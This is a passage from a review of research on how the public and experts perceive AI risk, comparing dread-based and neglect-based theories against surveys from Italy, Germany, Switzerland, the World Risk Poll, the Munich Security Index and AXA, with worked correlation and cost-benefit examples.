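Like Berger and colleagues, Weber thinks that people worry too little about rare events on average, but too much just after one has happened. The evidence includes two experiments in which a rare bad outcome mattered much less to people who had learned about it from experience. People chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine cards in ten paid $10 and the rest paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Among people who learned about the decks by drawing cards, 24 per cent chose the certain $9, compared with 72 per cent of those who saw the odds on a pie chart.

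Weber's explanation is that people give recent events more weight. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and someone updates their estimate every year, giving the past year a weight of 20 per cent and their old estimate 80 per cent. A disaster raises the estimate from almost nothing to about 20 per cent. After ten years without a disaster it has fallen to 2 per cent, and after fourteen it is below the true 1 per cent and still falling. This person underestimates the risk in nearly nine years out of ten, and overestimates it in the others by up to twenty times.

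Wiener also expects both mistakes. In slides published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, he separates unusual risks that people can easily call to mind from those they cannot, and notes that crises often prompt governments to make policy on risk. A vivid AI accident would move AI from the second group to the first. Low concern today is therefore no evidence against a prediction of panic later.

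This argument could be used to explain away any result. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, most US commercial insurance policies still covered terrorism without naming it, and Kunreuther reports that insurers charged nothing for that coverage. It is hard to say in advance what would count as a vivid warning if an attack on a famous skyscraper did not.

Researchers should therefore decide beforehand what counts as a big accident. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, has a usable threshold of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62 per cent chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, an even chance of coming by 2035. The period before the first big accident could therefore be long.

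### The clash over unfamiliarity

The theories contradict each other on one point, the effect of unfamiliarity. In the psychometric paradigm, unfamiliarity makes a hazard seem riskier, while in neglect theory it makes a disaster hard to imagine and so easy to ignore.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, accept part of each theory. They argue that people who can easily think of an example may take too many precautions, and that people who can't will take too few. This doesn't settle which prediction holds for AI, because almost everyone has seen an AI catastrophe in a film but nobody remembers a real one.

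The two predictions are hard to test against each other partly because "unfamiliar" can describe either a technology or an accident. Chatbots are becoming familiar, but an AI catastrophe is still unprecedented. Both theories predict that fear will fall as more people use AI, so observing that fall wouldn't decide between them. In the paradigm, fear falls because the technology is no longer new, while in neglect theory it falls because people keep using chatbots without a disaster. A better experiment would describe AI accidents of equal size and separately vary how new the technology is and how easily readers can picture the accident.

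Questionnaires that ask people to rate a danger also favour the paradigm, because they make people think about the danger, and neglect affects people who aren't thinking about it. People who rate AI as a high risk may therefore still neglect it in ordinary life. Asking them to name the country's biggest problems, without mentioning AI, would be a fairer test.

Weber offers a possible way to reconcile the theories. People sometimes give a small probability too much weight and sometimes ignore it, and Weber suggests that which they do may depend on the hazard's position on the map of dread risk and unknown risk. The electric shock experiment fits this idea, since the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful shock but only $1 to avoid the same chance of losing $20. But the shock is a single example, and Weber presented the idea as something for others to investigate.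 If it is right, which prediction holds for AI depends on whether people actually dread a catastrophe or merely agree that it would be bad.

### Overreaction compared with what?

Critics of the anti-nuclear movement compared people's fear with the number of deaths. That comparison works for hazards with a long record, such as cars. No one has died in an AI catastrophe, so by this standard any worry about one is an overreaction. By the same standard, fear of nuclear war would have been an overreaction in every year since 1945. McMillan and colleagues point out in their review that the past frequency of a rare event is often an unreliable guide to its real probability.

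The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers 272 experts and 24 kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, false information and unemployment. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger.

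| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress (medians) |
| Grace and colleagues | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% or 10%, depending on the question (medians) |
| *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* | existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% in the worried group, 0.12% in the sceptical group |
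| MIT | for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2030 | at least 10% for each of 18 risks (means) |

The worried and sceptical groups differ by a factor of about 170. MIT's figures look the most alarming, but its definition of catastrophe also includes intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, and a few very high answers can raise a mean.

Question wording also affects experts' answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked others for the probability that this would happen by a given year. The first wording implied a wait of 17 years and the second 34. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the survey framed its questions about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the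 survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have made people underrate the method. Three differently worded questions about extinction did give similar medians, which is somewhat reassuring, but all three prompted the researchers to think about extinction.

Experts who say the public is overreacting may not think the danger is small. In the same survey, 55 per cent of the researchers asked said people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 58 per cent of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5 per cent chance.

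Expert estimates can therefore be used to detect only large errors. Nobody can show that a person who gives AI catastrophe a 5 per cent chance is overreacting. Experts agree more about the smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and the public seems to underestimate its likelihood. The median superforecaster put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for experts and 35 per cent for the public.

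The most useful standard for action compares what a precaution costs with the harm it prevents. Suppose a safety programme costs $80 billion, the disaster would kill 800 million people, and saving a life is worth $1 million. The programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points:

800 million lives × $1 million × 0.0001 = $80 billion

The programme has to remove only a thousandth of the risk if the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, but a twelfth if the chance is 0.12 per cent. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore both support the programme if they thought it would work well enough.

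Nobody knows how well most precautions against AI catastrophe would work. The MIT experts thought that practical, cost-effective measures would reduce the number of risks with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from 18 to five, but they were judging a broad package with no price attached. MIT also uses a simpler test, noting that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Regulators can apply a fixed limit like this without pricing everything, but they can't use it to choose between precautions.

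Precautions can also do harm. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say that the public reaction to Three Mile Island stopped construction of new American nuclear plants for 30 years, and that pollution from the coal and oil plants built instead surely damaged more people's health than the accident did. If the accident was the main reason construction stopped, the public clearly overreacted, even though its fear was understandable.

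Zeckhauser and Sunstein add in a footnote that people who ignore probabilities will do too *little* about likely dangers. In the shock experiment, the median payment to avoid a 99 per cent chance of a shock was $10, barely more than for a 1 per cent chance. So if the most pessimistic experts are right about AI, probability neglect could lead people to underreact.

### Nuclear war

Nuclear war shows why the measures need to be kept separate. Nuclear weapons were at the extreme of dread risk on the 1987 map. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, Fiske's review from the same year, found that ordinary adults believed such a war would be horrific but felt and did little about it. A rating scale would have recorded intense dread in people who might have shown hardly any during a week of observation.

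The mass protests of the Cold War don't contradict this, because Fiske was writing about the average citizen. A march of a million people would have included less than 1 per cent of Americans. For AI too, a large protest movement could coexist with widespread indifference, and governments might respond to the movement or to the indifference.

Public concern about nuclear war could also provide a test without an accident. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a review of research since the Cold War, warns that nuclear threats may be at levels not seen since the worst periods of the Cold War. If experts think a danger has grown but public concern hasn't, that is better evidence of neglect than low concern at a single moment.

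### Climate change and the coronavirus

*Credible Threat* (Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues, 2020) compared perceptions of the coronavirus pandemic, a new hazard in the middle of its first disaster, with perceptions of climate change, an older and slower one. (The lead author is Ann Bostrom, a risk researcher, not the philosopher Nick Bostrom.) In April 2020, the study randomly assigned 3,203 American internet users to answer questions about one or the other. The full set had 15 items, covering threat, dread, control, fairness, morality and knowledge, but each person answered only ten questions.

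People saw both AI and the coronavirus as very threatening, unfairly distributed and hard to control. They rated the coronavirus as only slightly more dreadful and more threatening to humanity than AI, even though it was then disrupting their daily lives. They also thought that scientists understood the coronavirus less well, and that they themselves could do more about it.

For both hazards, people who saw more threat supported more government-funded research into reducing it. How well people thought they and scientists understood the hazard made no clear difference to their support. This suggests that if people come to want action on AI, it will be because they feel threatened by it, not because it seems poorly understood. But Bostrom and colleagues combined dread with judgments of threat in a single scale, so their results can't show which of the two mattered.

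The topic of the questionnaire also affected people's answers. Everyone asked about policy saw the same six research policies, three for pandemics and three for climate change. Among those whose earlier questions were about the coronavirus, 64 per cent supported none of the climate policies, compared with 41 per cent of those whose earlier questions were about climate change. A few minutes of thinking about a hazard seems to have changed how much people wanted done about it. Still, people who supported more policies on one hazard also tended to support more on the other (a correlation of 0.41), so worry about one did not simply replace worry about the other.

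People supported about twice as many of the pandemic policies as the climate policies. Neglect theory would attribute this to the vividness of the pandemic they were living through. But the pandemic policies were for vaccines, tests and treatments, while the climate policies included controversial research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The study also can't show whether people neglected pandemics beforehand. Showing that would require answers to the same questions from 2019, when few people had any reason to think about a coronavirus.

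### Observations that would decide

For AI catastrophe, the following findings would help to choose between the theories.

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| With the harm held equal, people fear an AI accident more when the technology is newer | the psychometric paradigm |
| People become much more concerned once they can picture how an accident would happen | neglect theory |
| People call AI catastrophe terrifying on a questionnaire but hardly ever name it as a major problem unprompted | the paradigm for feeling, neglect theory for rank |
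| The public's probability estimates are below those of nearly all experts | neglect theory |
| Before any major accident, people demand precautions too costly to justify even on pessimistic estimates | the prediction of overreaction |
| AI kills more than 50 people in one event and public concern barely changes | neither theory |

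## How people rate AI against other hazards

Few researchers have asked people to rate AI alongside other hazards on the scales for dread risk and unknown risk. The clearest example, *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025), compares AI with six everyday digital hazards. Larger surveys rank AI among national and global problems, but they don't measure dread or familiarity.

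### Seven digital hazards in Italy

In April 2025 Carbone and colleagues recruited 300 Italian-speaking workers through Prolific, a website where people take part in research. All used digital tools at work, and 156 worked in information technology (IT), because the researchers wanted about half the sample from that sector. An IT company, Laus Informatica, funded the study and employed one of the researchers.

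Participants read a short definition of each hazard, rated how risky it was from 1 to 7, and then rated it on nine more seven-point scales. The dread score averaged five of these: whether the harm is uncontrollable, whether many people are exposed, whether the risk is terrifying, whether it is fatal, and whether people take it involuntarily. The unknown score averaged the other four: whether the effects are delayed, whether the risk is new, whether workers know it, and whether experts know it. The midpoint of both scores is 4.

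| Hazard | Risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords, PINs and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware (harmful software) | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing (emails that trick people into clicking harmful links) | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing personal information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
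| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

AI was rated the most unknown of the seven hazards, almost a full point above social media, and came fourth on dread. Yet only internet browsing got a lower risk rating, and malware scored more than two points higher than AI. Unfamiliarity was therefore not enough on its own to make a hazard seem dangerous.

Carbone and colleagues mapped hazards by dread and unknown risk, and AI fell in the quadrant where both were high. However, its dread score was only 0.39 above the midpoint, and every other hazard except internet browsing also scored above the midpoint for dread. AI was the only hazard that scored above the midpoint for unknown risk.

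Participants disagreed more about the risk of AI than about any other hazard. The standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings spread around the average, was 1.55 for AI and 0.84 for malware. AI's middling average therefore combines ratings from some people who thought it fairly safe and others who thought it very risky.

The definitions probably lowered AI's risk rating. Participants read that malware can damage a computer system, and that phishing and both kinds of theft are the work of cybercriminals. They read that generative AI creates "original content such as images, texts, or videos", with ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E among the examples. The definitions of social media sharing and internet browsing didn't mention harm either, and those two activities and AI received the three lowest risk ratings. Because participants were comparing a tool with several crimes, it would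 have been fairer to compare phishing with phishing that uses emails written by AI.

The dread score is also hard to interpret. Carbone and colleagues asked how many people are exposed to each hazard but not whether it could kill many people at once, so they left out catastrophic potential, one of the main components of dread risk. They also published only the average of the five scales. A 6 for the number of people exposed and a 4 on each of the other scales would average 4.4, almost exactly AI's score. Participants may therefore have thought that many people are exposed to AI without finding it especially terrifying.

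Ratings of AI also depend on which other hazards people are asked to rate. Someone who has just rated identity theft may find a chatbot mild, but might find it alarming after rating bicycles and food colouring. The results show how workers in one country, half of them in IT, rated generative AI against other computer-related hazards. They don't show how people would rate a system more capable than humans, because no question covered one.

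### Dread and unfamiliarity as predictors

Correlations can compare people who rate the same hazard, or they can compare the average ratings of different hazards. The Italian data allow both.

Among the 300 participants, those who rated AI higher on dread also tended to think it riskier. The correlation was 0.47, the highest of the seven hazards. Social media sharing had the lowest, at 0.26. Dread therefore accounts for about 22 per cent of the variance in how risky people thought AI was, close to Sjöberg's estimate that the psychometric paradigm explains 20 per cent of the variance among individuals.

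Unfamiliarity barely predicted how risky people thought a hazard was. Its correlation with the perceived risk of AI was −0.05, which is not significantly different from zero, so people who found AI strange were no more worried about it than people who felt they understood it. For the other hazards, the correlation ranged from −0.17 for malware to 0.12 for internet browsing.

This finding counts against the idea that people will stop fearing AI once they are used to it, but doesn't refute it, because the study didn't follow anyone over time as they learned about AI. Unfamiliarity might also frighten some people and leave others indifferent, and the two effects could cancel out.

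A habit of choosing high numbers is unlikely to explain all of the 0.47 correlation, because it should also have raised the correlations between unfamiliarity and risk, which were close to zero.

Comparing the seven hazards gives a different result. The averages in the first table illustrate how to calculate a correlation. Across the seven hazards, the average risk rating is 5.39 and the average dread score is 4.35. The next table shows how far each hazard is from these two averages, and the product of the two differences.

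| Hazard | Risk, compared with average | Dread, compared with average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | +0.95 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Identity theft | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.23 |
| Malware | +0.88 | +0.38 | +0.34 |
| Phishing | +0.75 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Social media sharing | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Generative AI | −1.45 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Internet browsing | −2.01 | −0.62 | +1.24 |

The product of a hazard's risk and dread differences is positive when the hazard is above average on both measures or below average on both. The products add up to about 1.8. The squared risk differences add up to 9.18 and the squared dread differences to 0.63. The square root of the product of these two sums, about 2.4, is the largest total the products could have reached. The correlation is 1.8 divided by 2.4, or 0.75.

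The same calculation for unknown risk gives −0.56, so people tended to rate less familiar hazards as less risky. Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same tendency in their much more varied list of 30 hazards.

But internet browsing supplies more than two-thirds of the 1.8. Leaving out a single hazard changes both correlations a lot:

| Hazards included | Dread and risk | Unfamiliarity and risk |
|---|---|---|
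| All seven | 0.75 | −0.56 |
| Without generative AI | 0.91 | −0.27 |
| Without internet browsing | 0.38 | −0.93 |

Leaving out AI would make dread seem to explain perceived risk more fully, and leaving out browsing would strengthen the case that people fear familiar hazards more. Even with all seven hazards, the correlation of 0.75 between dread and perceived risk just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The seven are not a random sample of digital hazards, but if they were, the true correlation with dread could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.96. The correlation with unfamiliarity could be anywhere from strongly negative (about −0.92) to modestly positive (about 0.33).

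The correlations among 300 people are much more reliable, but they show who worries about AI, not why people worry about it less than about malware.

### Experts on malware found AI unfamiliar too

Carbone and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by their patterns of dread and unknown scores, then named the groups. For each group, the table shows how much members said they knew about cybersecurity, from 1 to 7, and how AI's unknown score compared with that of the next most unknown hazard.

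| Group | Share of participants | Expertise | AI, unknown | Next hazard, unknown | AI, dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant Realists | 12% | 4.89 | 4.07 | 2.93 | 4.67 |
| Under-concerned Optimists | 32% | 4.60 | 4.42 | 3.32 | 4.12 |
| Anxious & Uncertain | 25% | 4.12 | 4.79 | 3.89 | 4.95 |
| Concerned Bystanders | 30% | 3.81 | 4.52 | 3.88 | 4.10 |

Every group rated AI the most unknown hazard. The gap was widest among the Vigilant Realists, who rated their own expertise highest and 78 per cent of whom worked in IT. Their knowledge of computers evidently didn't make them feel they understood generative AI, so ignorance about computers is less likely to be the whole explanation for AI's high unknown score.

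The four groups overlap, although their names suggest distinct kinds of person. A standard measure of how well groups separate runs from −1 to 1, with values near zero indicating overlap, and here it averaged 0.10. Carbone and colleagues call this moderate, but it is closer to weak, so the groups are better seen as a convenient way to divide a population that has no clear divisions.

Participants were also optimistic about their own risk from cyber threats. They compared it with that of people of the same age and IT expertise, on a scale from −2 (much less at risk) to 2 (much more). IT workers averaged −1.12 and the others −0.56. People cannot all be less at risk than their peers, although this sample may have been unusually careful. Carbone and colleagues did not ask the question about AI separately. If the same optimism applies to AI, people could rate it as risky in general and still see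 little reason to protect themselves.

### AI in the Basel Risk Norms

A more useful map of perceived risk would show AI beside nuclear power, climate change, pandemics and gene technology. The Basel Risk Norms, by Hussain and colleagues, come closest because they include both AI and nuclear energy. On average, about 150 people rated how risky each item was, and about 47 others rated it on nine characteristics.

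Hussain and colleagues don't report AI's scores in the text of their article, but the scores are in the data they published separately. The scores are now dated, because the team finished collecting them on 10 October 2022, about seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants saw only the name of each risk, so they had to decide for themselves what "artificial intelligence" meant at a time when few people had talked to a capable chatbot.

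Old scores can still be useful as a baseline. If researchers asked the same questions today, they could measure how much AI's ratings had changed on each of the nine scales. They could also check whether nuclear energy's ratings had changed, which would help to separate a change in views about AI from a general change in mood. Fox-Glassman and Weber made this kind of comparison when they reran the Oregon study, but the original 30 hazards did not include AI.

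Researchers can estimate missing scores from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words' meanings. Hussain and colleagues found that embeddings from text, combined with embeddings from people's word associations, predict perceived risk almost as well as the nine scales do. The combined vocabulary has 11,895 words, more than ten times as many as the list of risks. In principle, a researcher could use this method to estimate how risky people find chatbots without surveying them. But the embeddings reflect how people used words when the data were collected, so they would be least reliable for a subject that has changed as fast as AI.

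There seems to be no newer published map that puts AI beside the other major hazards. Bostrom and colleagues compared the coronavirus with climate change in 2020 but did not include AI. No one seems to have asked people to rate superintelligence on the nine scales, either. The argument for overreaction starts from the claim that AI has the qualities of a dreaded, unknown hazard. That claim therefore rests mostly on analysts' descriptions of AI, not on people's ratings of it.

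### Help or harm in the World Risk Poll

The World Risk Poll, which Gallup carries out for a British safety charity, asks people in most of the world's countries about dangers to their safety. Its samples are much better than those of most academic studies. According to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*, the 2019 poll asked whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years.

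Answers varied widely by region. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 49 per cent expected AI to do mostly harm, as did 47 per cent in North America, 43 per cent in Europe, 25 per cent in Southeast Asia and 11 per cent in East Asia. A sample from one country, such as Italy, is therefore a poor guide to how people in general see AI.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Digital World* (2024) reports on Gallup's 2021 interviews with 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. Worldwide, 39 per cent thought AI would mostly help and 28 per cent thought it would mostly harm. Men were more optimistic than women, at 42 per cent compared with 35 per cent. In the United States, 32 per cent expected mostly help and 34 per cent mostly harm, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*. Among people who said religion was important in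 their daily lives, 32 per cent expected AI to help, compared with 48 per cent of everyone else.

The most revealing figure may be the 30 per cent who had no opinion or said they didn't know. A seven-point scale has no option for these answers. If these people have to choose a number, many will probably pick one near the middle, and a researcher will record moderate concern where there is none, which would hide the kind of neglect that neglect theory predicts.

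However, people can consider something risky without thinking it does "mostly harm". Most people would say that cars are dangerous but mostly help. The question covers all the effects of AI together, so people who fear AI considerably can still give a favorable answer because they are optimistic about its benefits. The wording might also have made people think of robots more than of software.

Both sets of answers predate ChatGPT. Gallup interviewed another 143,459 people in 2025, but Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists AI among the subjects that earlier waves introduced. It gives the new wave's priorities as beliefs about climate change, extreme weather and warnings of natural disasters.

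### AI among national and global risks

Newer surveys show AI rising quickly, though from a low position. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) reports a November 2025 poll of 11,099 people from the G7 group of rich democracies and from Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Respondents rated 32 risks to their own country, including "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence".

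Respondents answered five questions about each risk: how great it was, how much damage it would do, how soon it might happen, whether it would increase in the next year, and how prepared their country was. The index gives equal weight to all five. The table shows where some of the risks ranked in the G7 countries.

| Risk | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 4th | 1st |
| Climate change | 1st | 6th |
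| AI and autonomous robots | 29th | 17th |
| Use of nuclear weapons by an aggressor | 23rd | 23rd |
| A future pandemic | 6th | 24th |

AI climbed more places than any other risk in the G7 countries. In Brazil, China, India and South Africa it rose more slowly, from 23rd to 18th. Pandemics fell in the ranking, which is the sort of change Weber would expect, and this also helped AI's position. A risk can rise in a ranking because people worry more about it or less about others. In most of the countries, people saw most risks as less serious in 2025 than in 2024.

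The index doesn't measure dread, which explains how AI ranked above something as dreaded as nuclear weapons. People could be terrified of nuclear war but think it unlikely to happen soon, and they would then rate it lower on two of the five questions. For the same reason, a low score for AI wouldn't show that people are calm about it.

Some worry about AI is probably also counted under other risks. People in the G7 countries ranked cyberattacks first and disinformation campaigns third, and AI can contribute to both. Someone who fears fake videos during elections might rate disinformation as a severe risk and AI as a moderate one.

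The *Future Risks Report* (2026) from the French insurer AXA shows a sharper rise. The polling company Ipsos asked 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries to rank 20 risks by how much they could affect society. "AI and big data" rose from seventh the year before to second, behind climate change. Among 4,345 experts, it ranked first, above climate change for the first time.

Part of that rise may come from changes to the list of risks. According to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), the previous survey covered 25 risks, so AI moved from seventh out of 25 to second out of 20. If AXA merged or removed risks that used to rank above AI, AI would rise without anyone changing their mind. AXA UK's *The AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) shows that the British public ranked risks including terrorism, social tensions and energy above AI. The AI category also includes "big data", so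 it counts people who worry about privacy but not about AI.

AXA's experts are not AI specialists either. In 2025, 82 per cent of them worked at AXA, mainly in risk management. An insurer also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to new risks, although this interest doesn't easily explain why AI rose and other new risks did not.

The 2025 survey gives little evidence that the public saw AI as uniquely out of control. A third thought their national authorities were prepared for the risks of AI, almost the same share as for climate change (32 per cent), social tensions (33 per cent) and geopolitical tensions (33 per cent). For 22 of the 25 risks, half or fewer thought the authorities were prepared.

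AI's rank among hazards can depend heavily on how far ahead people look. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a survey that asks respondents, who are not a sample of the general public, to consider risks over the next two years and the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the biggest rise of any risk. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over two years, and cyber insecurity ranked sixth.

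The Munich index gives extra points to risks that seem imminent or likely to grow within a year, while AXA's survey asks about the next five to ten years. This difference may explain much of the gap between AI's 17th place in the Munich index and its second place in AXA's survey. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the public became much more frightened between the two surveys.

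## How ratings change with the use or harm described, and between public and experts

Surveys that rank AI among national and global risks treat it as a single item, but the same person might fear one use of AI and welcome another. Some researchers have therefore asked people about particular uses, abilities and harms.

### Seventy-one statements about AI

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 people chosen to represent the population of Germany. The survey used 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them, drawn at random, so about 230 people rated each statement. Some statements were mundane, such as AI helping people with their tasks, and some were speculative, such as AI considering humans a threat.

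People rated how likely each statement was to come true, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether they saw it as positive or negative overall, which Brauner and colleagues call its value. The scales had six points and no neutral option, and the researchers converted the averages to a range from −100 to 100. The researchers also asked about risk to society, but left those answers out because they correlated so strongly with the answers about personal risk (0.93).

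| Statement | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| AI supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| AI determines warfare | 24 | 66 | −23 | −51 |
| AI decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 25 | 58 | −30 | −46 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
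| AI drives cars independently | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| AI carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| AI improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 |
| AI creates valuable works of art | 15 | −11 | −38 | −16 |
| AI is humorous | −18 | −23 | −7 | 10 |

Average risk across the 71 statements was 35. Only three statements scored below zero for risk: the last two in the table and AI as a conversation partner in elderly care. Only 16 had a positive value. The differences between statements are more informative than these figures. The researchers wrote the statements, and many describe something bad, so the figures are a poor guide to feelings about AI in general.

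An AI helper scored 2 for risk, whereas AI that decides court cases scored 65. This fits a rough profile in which a chatbot is a hazard people choose and an automated decision is one others impose on them. Germans rated AI that is more intelligent than humans at 49 for risk, below AI that hires and fires, although by the same profile it should be far more frightening than either a chatbot or an automated decision. When they had to choose one priority for governing AI, 45 per cent picked human control and supervision, followed by transparency at 13 per cent.

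The end of humanity ranked surprisingly low for personal risk, 28th out of 71 statements and below AI that writes the news. A low likelihood could explain that, but it can't explain the value ratings, because people gave those assuming the statement had come true. They still rated the destruction of humanity less negatively than AI supervising their private life, and even rated it more useful than AI that creates valuable art.

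Some people probably answered carelessly, which pulls every average towards the middle. Others may have treated the statement as science fiction and not pictured it, as neglect theory would predict. A moderate score on a scale like this is therefore weak evidence that people have thought about extinction and find it only moderately bad.

### Mistakes, tasks and named harms

German respondents saw little risk in AI that diagnoses illness, but Swiss respondents in a similar survey gave diagnosis the highest risk rating of 17 tasks. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, surveyed 923 people in German-speaking Switzerland. Diagnosis scored 72 out of 100, just ahead of court judgments, driving and choosing a medical treatment, at 71 each. Composing a song scored 25. The two surveys' results are compatible because the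 Swiss question asked how high the risk would be if something went wrong. Someone can expect a diagnostic program to be useful and still think a wrong diagnosis would be terrible.

Michel and Siegrist also asked how much of each task AI should do, from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). The averages were highest for searching for information (67), weather forecasts (62) and programming (62), and lowest for court judgments (22), hiring (26) and driving (28). Few people wanted to keep AI out of a task completely, and even for court judgments only 24 per cent did.

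Perceived risk only partly explains these preferences. People rated composing songs as the least risky task, but wanted AI to do only a third of it. Across the 17 tasks, the correlation between perceived risk and the preferred share for AI was −0.30. The correlation was weak partly because people saw many risky tasks, such as diagnosis, as objective, and they were more willing to give AI objective tasks. When Michel and Siegrist compared tasks that people saw as equally objective, risk had a much stronger effect. Objectivity and risk together explained half of the variance among tasks.

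Naming a harm also seems to increase concern. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 students, most of them in computing courses at one American university. The students rated their concern about harms such as loss of privacy, then the risk of realistic products that could cause those harms, without being told which harm each product stood for. Concern about privacy averaged 3.98 out of 5, while the risk of a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits averaged 3.14. Overall, named harms averaged 3.70 and products 2.98.

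The gap was small for bias in hiring, perhaps because people already associate hiring software with bias. It was largest for psychological effects, where the product was an assistant that manages tasks and routines. Part of the gap may come from wording, since one set of questions asked about concern and the other about risk. But the Italian workers also rated named crimes as far riskier than generative AI. A poll about "AI bias" and a poll about "AI that matches applicants to jobs" could therefore give different impressions of the same public.

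### How risk and benefit add up

Brauner and colleagues used regression, which finds the formula that best predicts one rating from others, to see how risk and benefit relate to value. For the averages of the 71 statements, the formula is:

value = 1.4 − 0.50 × risk + 0.71 × benefit

For medical diagnosis, with a risk of 21 and a benefit of 32, the formula predicts a value of about 14, and the actual rating was 16. For warfare it predicts −48, and the actual rating was −51. The formula explains 96 per cent of the variance among statements. A 10-point increase in risk lowers the predicted value by about 5 points, and a 10-point increase in benefit raises it by about 7, if the other rating stays the same.

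Brauner and colleagues conclude that benefits matter more than risks in how people judge AI. The wording of the questions may exaggerate this, because "useful" and "positive" are close in meaning. Ratings of usefulness and positivity had a correlation of 0.90 across the statements. Still, the result does not fit well with the view that dread dominates opinion about AI. Germans gave self-driving cars a risk rating slightly above average, but thought them useful enough to rate them slightly positive overall.

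How likely people thought a statement was had almost no correlation with its value (0.05). The question asked people to assume the statement was true, so this isn't probability neglect. Likelihood was also only weakly correlated with risk (0.15). A likely harm should seem riskier than an unlikely one, but the list also includes good things, such as AI that improves our health, which have no reason to seem riskier as they become more likely. Among the 16 statements with a value below −40, the correlation between likelihood and risk is 0.35. We would expect a positive correlation if people took probability into account, but with only 16 statements it could be chance.

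### The affect heuristic

People often judge riskier things to be less beneficial, although we might expect actual risk and benefit to rise together, since dangerous things often survive because they are useful. Psychologists explain this by the affect heuristic, in which people consult a general feeling about something instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately. If they like a technology, they judge its benefits to be high and its risks low, and they do the reverse if they dislike it. Slovic thought this emotional shortcut might explain the road deaths after 11 September 2001.

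In the German data, risk and benefit had the expected negative correlation, at −0.52 across statements and −0.64 across people. People who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit in it.

Neither correlation proves that feelings are responsible. The first is partly due to the choice of statements, since crime is obviously harmful and better health is obviously good. That choice can't explain the second, because each person rated a random selection of statements. But the second could come from a reasonable belief, since someone who thinks AI makes a lot of mistakes should expect it to be both more harmful and less useful.

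The regression also can't show whether people combine risk and benefit into an overall verdict, as Brauner and colleagues imply, or whether the verdict comes first and shapes the other two ratings, as in the affect heuristic. The formula would fit equally well in both cases. A proper test has to change one rating and measure the effect on another, for example by telling people only about a technology's benefits and then asking about its risks. Finucane and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2000. Efendić and colleagues later repeated it and gave the result in their paper's title, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*.

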